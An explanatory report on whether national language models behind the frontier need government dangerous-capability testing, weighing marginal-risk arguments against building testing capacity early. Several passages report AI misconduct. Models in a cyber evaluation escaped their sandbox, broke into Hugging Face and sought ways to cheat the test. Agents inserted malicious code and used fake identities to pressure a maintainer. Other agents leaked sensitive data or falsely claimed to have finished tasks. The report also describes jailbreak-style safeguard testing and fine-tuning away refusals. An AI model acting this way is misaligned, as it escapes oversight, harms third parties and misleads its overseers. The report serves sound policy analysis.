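# Whether national language models behind the frontier need government testing for dangerous capabilities

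## National models, the frontier and what dangerous-capability testing involves

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, translate, write and program. The most capable ones come from a few companies in the United States and China. Many other governments now pay for their own models, often under the label "sovereign AI", and nearly all of these trail the leaders. A national model is a language model that a public body or a company builds with substantial state money, computing power or direction. The states that back such models have to decide how closely to examine them, and in particular whether a model weaker than those already on the market needs government testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

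### Why states build their own models

Commercial models learn mostly from English. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports estimates that only about 10% of the data behind current models is in other languages. The share is about 40% for the Swiss model Apertus, whose training data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and dialects of Swiss German. In India, a problem arises earlier, when software cuts text into tokens, which are short pieces of words. The more tokens a sentence needs, the more computing it takes. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, a company in the government's IndiaAI Mission, devised a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts. With this alphabet, Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

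Control of data is another motive. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. The migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, benefits most. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS (2026), describes an in-house service that lets the canton translate sensitive documents without relying on commercial providers.

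Some governments also fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears over access to foreign models sped up Seoul's push to control the systems that defend its critical infrastructure. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes the same wish not to be "tethered to anybody else".

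National model projects differ widely in ambition. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who co-leads Apertus, says it is not meant to compete with the leading private models. South Korea set out to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but officials have since conceded that rapid progress abroad changed the situation. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government now plans a separate programme for frontier models, to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). A testing policy that suits the Swiss project may therefore be a poor fit for the Korean one.

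### National models in 2026

A language model is made up of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Some open-weight projects also publish their training data and code, which lets outsiders reproduce the work.

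The risk of misuse depends most on whether a model's weights are open or closed. The host of a closed model can filter requests, monitor accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

- K-EXAONE 2.0, South Korea. LG AI Research released this model of 750 billion parameters in July 2026 under a science ministry project, with open weights and a licence that allows commercial use.
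- Apertus 1.5, Switzerland. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with CSCS on the centre's Alps supercomputer. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* gives its sizes as 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the weights, data and code are all public.
- K2 Horizon, United Arab Emirates. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, launched this family of six fully open models in September, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Middle East AI News counts it as part of the country's sovereign AI infrastructure.
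- Chariot-1, India. The IndiaAI Mission selected its developer as one of the first four teams to build sovereign models, and the government launched it on November 26, 2026. IANS reported that the team trained it from scratch in India, but gave neither a parameter count nor word on whether the weights are open.
- SEA-LION, Singapore. The national programme AI Singapore adapts existing models, Apertus among them, to Southeast Asian languages.
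- Lumen Sovereign, United Kingdom. This one is still a plan. The company Cosine intends to train it on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and has signed up BT, HSBC and BAE, as Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports.

Some of these programmes move quickly. According to 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, LG AI Research opened a free API on November 9 for K-EXAONE 2.5, which is version 2.0 with eight more weeks of training, and aims to finish the next model by January 2027. Apertus is updated more slowly. In November, version 1.5 was still the newest on the project's website (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus*), and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

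South Korea also has more than one national model, because the ministry runs its project as a contest. Four teams entered the second round in the summer of 2026, and all four put their models' weights online (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). The models range from 250 to 750 billion parameters, but each uses only 13 to 37 billion at a time, so they take much less computing power to run than their full size suggests. Three teams advanced, and the ministry is giving them about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of the year, up from around 768 in the first half (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

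LG is a private group, but its model counts as national because of the ministry's chips and contest. By the same test, DeepSeek falls outside the definition because it is a Chinese company that grew on private money. It still comes up constantly in arguments about national models, as the standard example of a developer that started behind and caught up fast. Its models are also very widely used. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

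### The frontier and the lag behind it

The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly released by a given date. Models that companies keep for internal use do not count. In Mozilla's snapshot for September 1, 2026, closed models held the first four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and open-weight models held the next four. A sub-frontier model is one clearly less capable than the frontier on the day it is released.

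That makes "sub-frontier" a relative term. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a model can trail the frontier of its own year and still outperform that of two years before. A hazardous threshold, by contrast, is the level of capability at which a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, and it does not change when another developer releases a better model.

Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and another model matching it. If the frontier reaches some level at time T and a national programme follows with a steady lag of L months, the programme reaches that level at T + L. A steady lag therefore delays a capability but does not prevent it. If the lag grows, the capability arrives later still, and a programme that stalls may never reach it.

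The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a range of four to eight months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, though, and a national programme with a thousand chips won't necessarily keep up with them.

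### What makes a capability dangerous

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill may not meet that definition. Musheno pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder, to which a model may add a few rungs. A state laboratory already has staff, materials and equipment, so those rungs can bring it to the gate, while the same help can leave a novice far below. For example, a novice who learns from a model how uranium enrichment works still lacks the centrifuges needed to do it.

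Anyone designing a test for dangerous capabilities has to name an actor and an outcome, because "dangerous" has no meaning without them. They also have to compare the model with the existing models and other tools that actor could already use, to find the marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the model adds.

Dangerous-capability testing measures a model's ability to cause or contribute to severe harm. Testers use prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. This can change the result considerably. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside software for planning and tool use raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over that of the strongest model with only a basic setup. A careless test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the institute acknowledges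 that its own results may understate what models can do.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest capability tests are automated. Testers give the model tasks with known answers, and a program marks the results. In a typical cybersecurity exercise, known as capture the flag, they hide a line of text in a practice program with a deliberate flaw, and the model passes if it finds the line. For biology and chemistry, the UK institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, which provides a human baseline for judging models. Such tests are quick to repeat, but they measure knowledge and isolated skills better than the ability to complete a long task.

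A simulated network attack is a more realistic test. Testers build a cyber range, a closed practice network of several machines, start the model on one of them and see whether it can reach a dummy file on another. The model has to explore, make a plan and recover from its mistakes. The range needs to be securely isolated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. According to CSIS, they did this partly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation.

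In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. A chemist might spend a day asking for help with a failed synthesis of aspirin, following up each vague answer, to see whether the advice would fix a real experiment. An automated test would grade only the first answer. Few people are qualified to do expert red-teaming, and the results depend on who does it.

The most direct test is a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Researchers might ask two groups of novices to grow a harmless yeast culture and give only one group the model. In one UK study, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only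 group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the other group had. When 153 people did the practical work in a real laboratory, in a trial that CSIS also cites, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed the whole sequence of steps. The two results are compatible because the first study tested written protocols and the second tested laboratory work, but a government that had run only the written study would have been more worried than one that had run both.

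Safeguard tests examine the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit misuse of a model, rather than the model's abilities. For example, a tester can instruct a model never to reveal a lemonade recipe and then record how long it takes to persuade the model to reveal it. The UK institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards on two models released six months apart, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. With an open-weight model, such a result holds only for the version the developer ships, because users can run the weights without any filter and can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small, chosen set of data).

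### Content-safety scores

Developers of national models like to publish results from content-safety benchmarks. Testers send the model a long list of awkward or offensive requests, such as one for a joke that demeans people from one province, and count how often it responds acceptably. K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two of these benchmarks, one for Korean and international safety standards and one for geopolitically sensitive subjects. LG AI Research reports an average of 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Max on the same two.

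Those figures measure how a model responds to harmful requests and are no evidence of what it could do. A model too weak to write a working program can score 100 by refusing every harmful request, and so can a model with the skills of a professional hacker. A low score is just as uninformative, since a weak model may agree to requests it can't carry out. Fine-tuning shows the difference most clearly, because a user who trains away a model's refusals lowers its score but leaves its skills in place. For a closed service, a high score is some evidence that one of the safeguards works, but it does not show whether K-EXAONE or DeepSeek would be more useful to an attacker.

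Official evaluations can also fail to measure dangerous capability. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that in the second round of the Korean contest, safety was one of seven fields, alongside others such as mathematics and Korean, in a benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points. If the seven counted equally, safety was worth about two points. That weighting is understandable because the contest existed to pick the most useful models, but a team's place in it is no evidence about dangerous capability.

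### The government testers and the dispute

A few countries have bodies that do, or could do, the more demanding tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and CSIS wants it to lead work on tests that compare what novices, experts and states can do with and without a model. South Korea's AI Safety Institute builds test data and tools. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks that include models that could help make chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight.

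People disagree about how much of this testing a national model behind the frontier needs. One side holds that such a model adds almost no risk, because anyone planning harm would choose a stronger one, and that documentation, content-safety benchmarks and a short automated capability test are enough, without expert red-teaming or human trials. The other side answers that a model behind the frontier can still cross a hazardous threshold, that fine-tuning can raise a released model's abilities, and that a state that waits for the danger to appear will have no testers ready. The question may soon arise in South Korea, where the government plans to train the existing national model further on cybersecurity data and launch the result by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*.

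## The case for light checks

Supporters of light checks point out that attackers can already download strong open-weight models for free. They argue that the government would therefore learn little it could use from weeks of expert testing on a weaker model from Switzerland or India.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published statement of this view. It was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Under the framework, open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, and models level with it need standardised tests. Releases "well below the frontier" need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-model community. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial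 interest in how strict the rules are. Like most of the writing behind this view, the framework covers open-weight models in general, so applying it to Apertus or K-EXAONE is an inference, though a natural one.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) first set out the marginal-risk framework, which compares open models with closed ones and with older technology, such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A study that leaves out the internet will therefore overstate the risk the model adds.

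The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on software that finds security flaws automatically:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they use automated tools to discover flaws in other people's software.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
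3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, run the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the team knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Closed models are easier to monitor, but looking for flaws is often legitimate work, so monitoring might not catch the misuse.
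5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Language models help defenders too, for example by letting a fuzzing tool cover more code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

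The team concluded that the marginal risk was low, but this finding has not held up well. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The six steps still work, but anyone who repeats them now starts from a much more dangerous baseline and can no longer take the assumptions in the last step for granted.

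The framework can also count against light checks. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose considerable marginal risk when people use them to make sexual images of others without consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let them do it without any skill, and many of those models run on a phone. Small models caused harm here because they were easy to use. Supporters of light checks can reply that making a fake image takes a far less capable model than carrying out a serious cyberattack or building a biological weapon.

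The same paper reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that, for most threats, the research was too thin to establish the size of the added risk in either direction. Some readers have taken the paper as reassurance. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, makes a stronger claim than the paper does when he describes it in a reading list as showing that language models "very marginally increased" the documented risks (Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*).

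### A worked example

Kapoor and colleagues describe marginal risk in words. For a single threat, it can take the form of a subtraction:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the new model − chance of harm with the best alternative

Attackers can still use their old tools when a new model comes out, so the first term has to reflect whichever tool they would then choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to break into a small firm's network succeeds 2% of the time with web search alone, 5% with a national model and 8% with the best open-weight model. An attacker who already uses the open-weight model has no reason to switch to the national one, even though the national model more than doubles the success rate of web search. Suppose also that the 1% of attackers who have so far relied on web search take up the national model because it handles their language well.

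| Attackers (invented figures) | Share of attempts | Success before release | Success after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the best open-weight model | 99% | 8% | 8% |
| Move from web search to the national model | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 7.94% | 7.97% |

The release adds three successful break-ins per 10,000 attempts, or 0.03 percentage points. If a government tested the model and blocked its release, it would prevent those three, but the other 794 would still happen. Supporters of light checks mainly conclude from the 794 that most of the danger comes from tools already in circulation, which testing a weaker model does nothing about.

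The result changes with the inputs. If half the attackers had been relying on web search, the same release would add 1.5 points. If someone fine-tuned the national model until it succeeded 10% of the time and every attacker adopted it, the increase would be about two points. The argument therefore holds only if attackers really use a strong alternative and the national model stays weaker than that alternative after others have modified it. Plausible alternatives include the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists among the key open-weight releases of the summer of 2026. But only measurement can show how a given national model compares. Tse and colleagues add that small increases can build up over many releases even when each one looks acceptable.

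### How governments and companies have used the comparison

President Biden asked for advice on models with widely available weights, and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments on the subject. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. NTIA recommended monitoring the risks and leaving the models then available unrestricted.

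NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology or from lesser models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Future models also had to add to what published weights already made possible. A national model behind the frontier will often fail this last condition because stronger weights are already public. Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported this kind of comparison.

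However, the agency warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also wanted the government to measure the lag between closed and open models and to keep its own technical experts. Its advice supports leaving weak models unrestricted, but gives little support to the idea that a government can do without testers.

Developers make the same comparison. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave more weight to harm beyond what existing technology allows than the company's earlier releases had, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. It compared the company's gpt-oss model with three Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Thinking Machines likewise asked whether releasing the weights of its Inkling models in 2026 would add material risk to that from existing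 open-weight models. Inkling was behind the frontier, much as a national model would be.

But Thinking Machines did far more than light checks to answer that question. It gave four outside organisations early access, and it trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and then measured what they could do. It found no material added risk. In its view, showing that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to obtain or customise could still make harm easier. So a developer can accept the marginal-risk argument and still want expert testing, if only to measure the marginal risk.

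### Scarce testers, small projects and delay

Expert testers are few, and supporters of light checks want them working on the strongest models. A specialist who spends a week questioning a mid-ranking model cannot spend that week on the model most likely to provide new help with a weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists proportionality among the general principles of risk management, and notes that ranking efforts to reduce risk helps organisations allocate resources. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* proposes tiers in which more advanced open models face stricter conditions before release.

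At the UK AI Security Institute's early pace of roughly 15 systems a year, examining the four models in the second round of South Korea's contest would take about three months. Saving that time helps only if the testers can use it on stronger models, and skipping K-EXAONE would not give a Korean official access to an unreleased American system.

Heavy testing also costs a small public project proportionately more than a large company. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model family, at about $6 million. If a full examination cost $600,000 (an invented figure), it would add 10% to that budget but only 0.06% to a budget of $1 billion. Rules that burden small developers most also protect the market leaders. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, call open models the only counterweight to the "duopoly" of Anthropic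 and OpenAI, and fear that regulation will strengthen it. They accept that open models which may reach the frontier are worth monitoring.

The burden argument is strongest against duties that a developer cannot perform. Kapoor and colleagues object in particular to strict liability and watermarking rules that would hold open developers responsible for what other people do with a downloaded model. But a developer can comply with a capability test before release, because it still has the model and can hand it over. If the state runs and pays for the test, most of the remaining burden is time.

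Delaying the release of a national model also delays its benefits. Tse and colleagues mention adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect, and use in places where sensitive data cannot leave the premises. Ticino's translation service is an example of the second. Delay would be especially awkward for a fast-moving programme. A six-week examination would take almost as long as the training that separates K-EXAONE 2.5 from 2.0. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal-risk framework offers no way to weigh added risk against benefits or to account for what is lost by holding a model back.

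A developer can make the delay less disruptive by opening access in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A canton that needed only a hosted translation service would not have to wait for the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The case for light checks relies on the risk of acting too early.

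### Defences that work against any model

Much of the harm from a misused model depends on weaknesses outside it. When a hospital patches a software flaw, it closes that flaw to every attacker, whether they found it with a Korean model, a Chinese one or no model. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request for sequences from dangerous pathogens, which hinders anyone who has good written instructions. In a fact sheet on its report, NTIA (2024) named limits on access to materials as one possible response to biological risk.

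In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) centre their programme on resilience of this kind, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and limiting their spread. A supporter of light checks can use the same reasoning to argue that, if dangerous tools will be available anyway, money is better spent on patching, which protects people from all of them, than on testing one weak model.

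Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not draw that conclusion about national models. They also plan to run frequent evaluations, including tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. Resilience and testing can support each other, since defenders need to know which attacks to prepare for. Tse and colleagues make resilience part of the threshold, so a model that is acceptable in a well-defended society may be unacceptable in a poorly defended one. The resilience argument is therefore weaker for a country whose hospitals are slow to patch their software.

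### What light checks include

The developer first documents the model. NTIA describes two common formats. Model cards give technical details, intended uses and test results, while data sheets explain where the training data came from and how people prepared it. The next step is to run content-safety benchmarks in the languages the model serves, to protect ordinary users from offensive or harmful answers.

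Only the short automated test measures dangerous capability. Testers could give the national model and the best open-weight alternative the same biology and chemistry questions and capture-the-flag exercises, with the same tools, and have a program mark the results. If the national model is clearly weaker, the examination ends without expert red-teaming or a human uplift trial. If it comes close to the alternative or beats it, the main reason for a light examination no longer applies, and supporters would have to accept a more thorough one.

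For models in their lowest risk category, Tse and colleagues ask for baseline safety practices, documentation and monitoring after release through existing feedback channels. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change, such as new training data or tools. But a model belongs in that category only if its risk would remain broadly acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. A short test of the shipped version cannot establish this. Someone would have to fine-tune the model and test it again, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, which is already more than a light check.

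## The case for building testing capacity early

A government that wants to fine-tune its model and test it again needs people who know how to do both. Advocates of early capacity argue that bringing such people together takes years, and that a dangerous model may arrive sooner. Their argument rests on several empirical claims, any of which evidence could refute. The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous stays fixed while every model improves, so a national model that trails the leaders by a constant lag will still reach it, only later. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the model can gain abilities after its release. No government can set up a testing institute in the weeks between a worrying result and a launch, so it has to start while its models are still harmless.

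### A fixed threshold and a moving follower

Suppose frontier models became able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure in January 2026, and a national programme trails them by 18 months (both figures are invented). The programme's model would gain the same ability in July 2027. By then it may rank far below the frontier models, but it would help a novice as much as they did in January 2026.

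This argument holds even if the lag grows, provided it grows by less than a month each month. A follower today is as capable as the frontier was on some earlier date, and as long as that date keeps moving forward, the follower is still approaching the threshold. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave a reason to expect the lag to grow somewhat. *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports him saying that domestic developers receive support equivalent to about 500 to 735 graphics processors, whereas a model on a par with Claude Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. But that is the computing power needed to match a recent leader, and the argument requires only that the programme eventually reach a fixed level of capability.

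Supporters of light checks can also answer that a lag gives society time to prepare. If a country patches its software and screens DNA orders during those 18 months, a model that would have been dangerous in 2026 may do less harm in 2027.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot undo publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version, but people who have built on the old one need not install it.

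A bad test result can stop a model's release if it comes beforehand, but afterwards it can only help hospitals, police and software companies work out what to prepare for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

Tse and colleagues go further and suggest lower capability thresholds for open weights than for closed models. They argue that only one professional team has to do the difficult work of removing a model's refusals. Once that team posts the result, ordinary users can download and run it as is. A capability that is tolerable behind a monitored service may therefore be too dangerous in open weights.

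This link holds for Apertus and K-EXAONE 2.0. It is much weaker for a national model that stays on government servers, as long as nobody steals the weights.

### Abilities that arrive after release

Improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers refine the model for particular tasks, or let it use more computing power on each answer. People who have downloaded the weights can do some of this themselves, so the results of a test on launch day may soon be out of date.

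The South Korean government itself plans to develop a cybersecurity model, which Bae expects to identify a wide range of software flaws. The public sector is due to get it first, and the government will then consider offering it to private companies. A model that helps a ministry find and patch flaws could also help an intruder find them. The new training is the reason to test the model, regardless of what K-EXAONE could do at release. Experiments are needed to measure how much such training can raise a weaker model's abilities.

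### Why the testers have to come first

In the invented example, the national model crosses the threshold in July 2027. If an institute takes two years to become useful, the government had to start building it in July 2025, six months before the frontier models crossed. The government can wait for the frontier models to cross before it starts only if building the institute takes less time than the lag. Researchers can measure both the lag and the time needed to build an institute.

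Germany is an example of a late start. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and the plan drew wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that by September four cities were competing to host the institute and the government still had many questions to settle about what it would do.

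Even an established institute has to keep rebuilding its tests. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Cisco wrote its own benchmark for its open security models because it had no better way to measure them. A government that bought a set of tests in 2024 and never updated them would have little use for them now.

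Inexperienced testers can also cause harm. Wählisch describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being evaluated at the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. If a leading institute can make this mistake, a new team facing a launch deadline is more likely to. Supporters of light checks can instead conclude that full tests carry their own risks and that governments should not run them without good reason.

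### Small increases and a rising total

The usual objection to this chain of reasoning is that a national model adds little marginal risk beyond that of models people can already download. Bengio and colleagues reply that increases in risk that look acceptable one by one can compound into a substantial total. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this the "boiling frog" scenario.

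The invented figures below show how this could happen. In this example, reviewers approve any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of some severe harm. A leader is a developer whose new model is the strongest available, and a follower is a national programme whose model is less capable than the leader's.

| Release (invented figures) | Added chance, in points | Total yearly chance |
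|---|---|---|
| Before any release | – | 1.00% |
| A, by a leader | 0.40 | 1.40% |
| B, by a leader | 0.40 | 1.80% |
| C, by a follower | 0.02 | 1.82% |
| D, by a leader | 0.40 | 2.22% |
| E, by a leader | 0.40 | 2.62% |
| F, by a follower | 0.02 | 2.64% |

Every release passes, but the chance of harm has more than doubled. The reviewers miss this because they compare each model with a world that already contains the previous ones. If they had compared release E with a world without modern AI, they would have seen an increase of about 1.6 points and refused it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names these two standards of comparison and finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. It recommends that they do so and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

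Most people who raise this objection still think marginal risk is worth assessing. The 2025 safety report calls it important for keeping measures proportional to the risk. But *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the whole concept for justifying "unacceptable risk-taking".

### The follower's reply

Supporters of light checks can fairly reply that the leaders cause nearly all of the rise. In the table, the two followers account for 0.04 of the 1.64 points, and if a government had blocked both, the total would still be 2.60%. Accumulation is therefore a reason to test the leaders, and a country without a leading developer can do little about it by testing its own model.

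The discussion under the LessWrong post gives a starker example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with all three. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points because the other two have already made disaster nearly certain, so a low marginal risk can be a sign that the total risk is very high.

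The reply also depends on conditions that may not hold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three that apply to misuse: malicious users must know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The paper is about companies that relax safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the conditions apply to national models too. A Korean fraudster may know K-EXAONE from work and never have tried to run a Chinese model, or may use one model to plan an attack and another to write convincing Korean.

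Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, consider their competitors' models when they assess marginal risk. Anthropic argued in its policy at the time that if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the risk by crossing it too. If every leading developer can point to the others in this way, none of them is accountable for the overall increase in risk. The argument that a model adds little risk because others already exist is therefore strongest for a programme far behind the frontier, and weakens as the programme catches up.

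A national programme behind the frontier can also come to publish the best downloadable model without speeding up. Bae noted that the United States has moved towards closed models, and that China could eventually do the same with the models it now publishes. If it did, the best downloadable model would stop improving, and a national programme that kept publishing weights would catch up with it and then surpass it.

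### The state as sponsor and judge

A government can act as an outside check on a private company's model, but when it pays for the model, its own money and prestige are at stake in a good result. South Korea's science ministry supplies chips to the teams in its contest, evaluates their models and decides who stays in. Motif Technologies, one of the eliminated teams, objected in August 2026 and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of the three surviving teams at 37, 35 and 31, but had received the lowest overall result. The ministry defended its weighting and said it would rule on the objection within 15 days (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). This left the ministry hearing a complaint about its own judgement, although the dispute was about usefulness and is not evidence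 that the ministry overlooked a danger.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of a larger institute overseen by the same ministry. It evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, and published a list of the models and test subjects but not the results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that some in the industry suspected the safety institute was uneasy about exposing the gap between foreign models and those in the ministry's project. That is conjecture, and the safety institute has since begun to publish more. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to release as much as possible unless the company refuses.

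A government that sponsors a model also has unusual power over it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a country with no frontier developer cannot regulate frontier models at the point of creation. It can, however, regulate a model it pays for at that point. *Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes tying grants and hosting to conditions such as documentation before launch, a log of later changes and safety audits for high-risk uses. By contrast, the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

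A conflict of interest makes reassuring findings about a model less believable, even though it does not make the model more dangerous. Adding testers under the same minister would not solve that problem. Wählisch proposes stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He fears that an institute without these protections could become an extension of industrial policy.

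### Ministries, infrastructure and foreign models

A national model is likely to be used where mistakes have serious consequences. Public decision-makers increasingly treat language model output as trusted input, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), and governments may want more control over the models they use for critical tasks. Even a weak model can do harm in these tasks without helping an attacker. In joint tests by the Korean and Singaporean institutes, AI agents following normal instructions sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information through poor judgement. Some claimed to have finished a task without running the necessary tool. Agents that were good at their work were not reliably careful with data.

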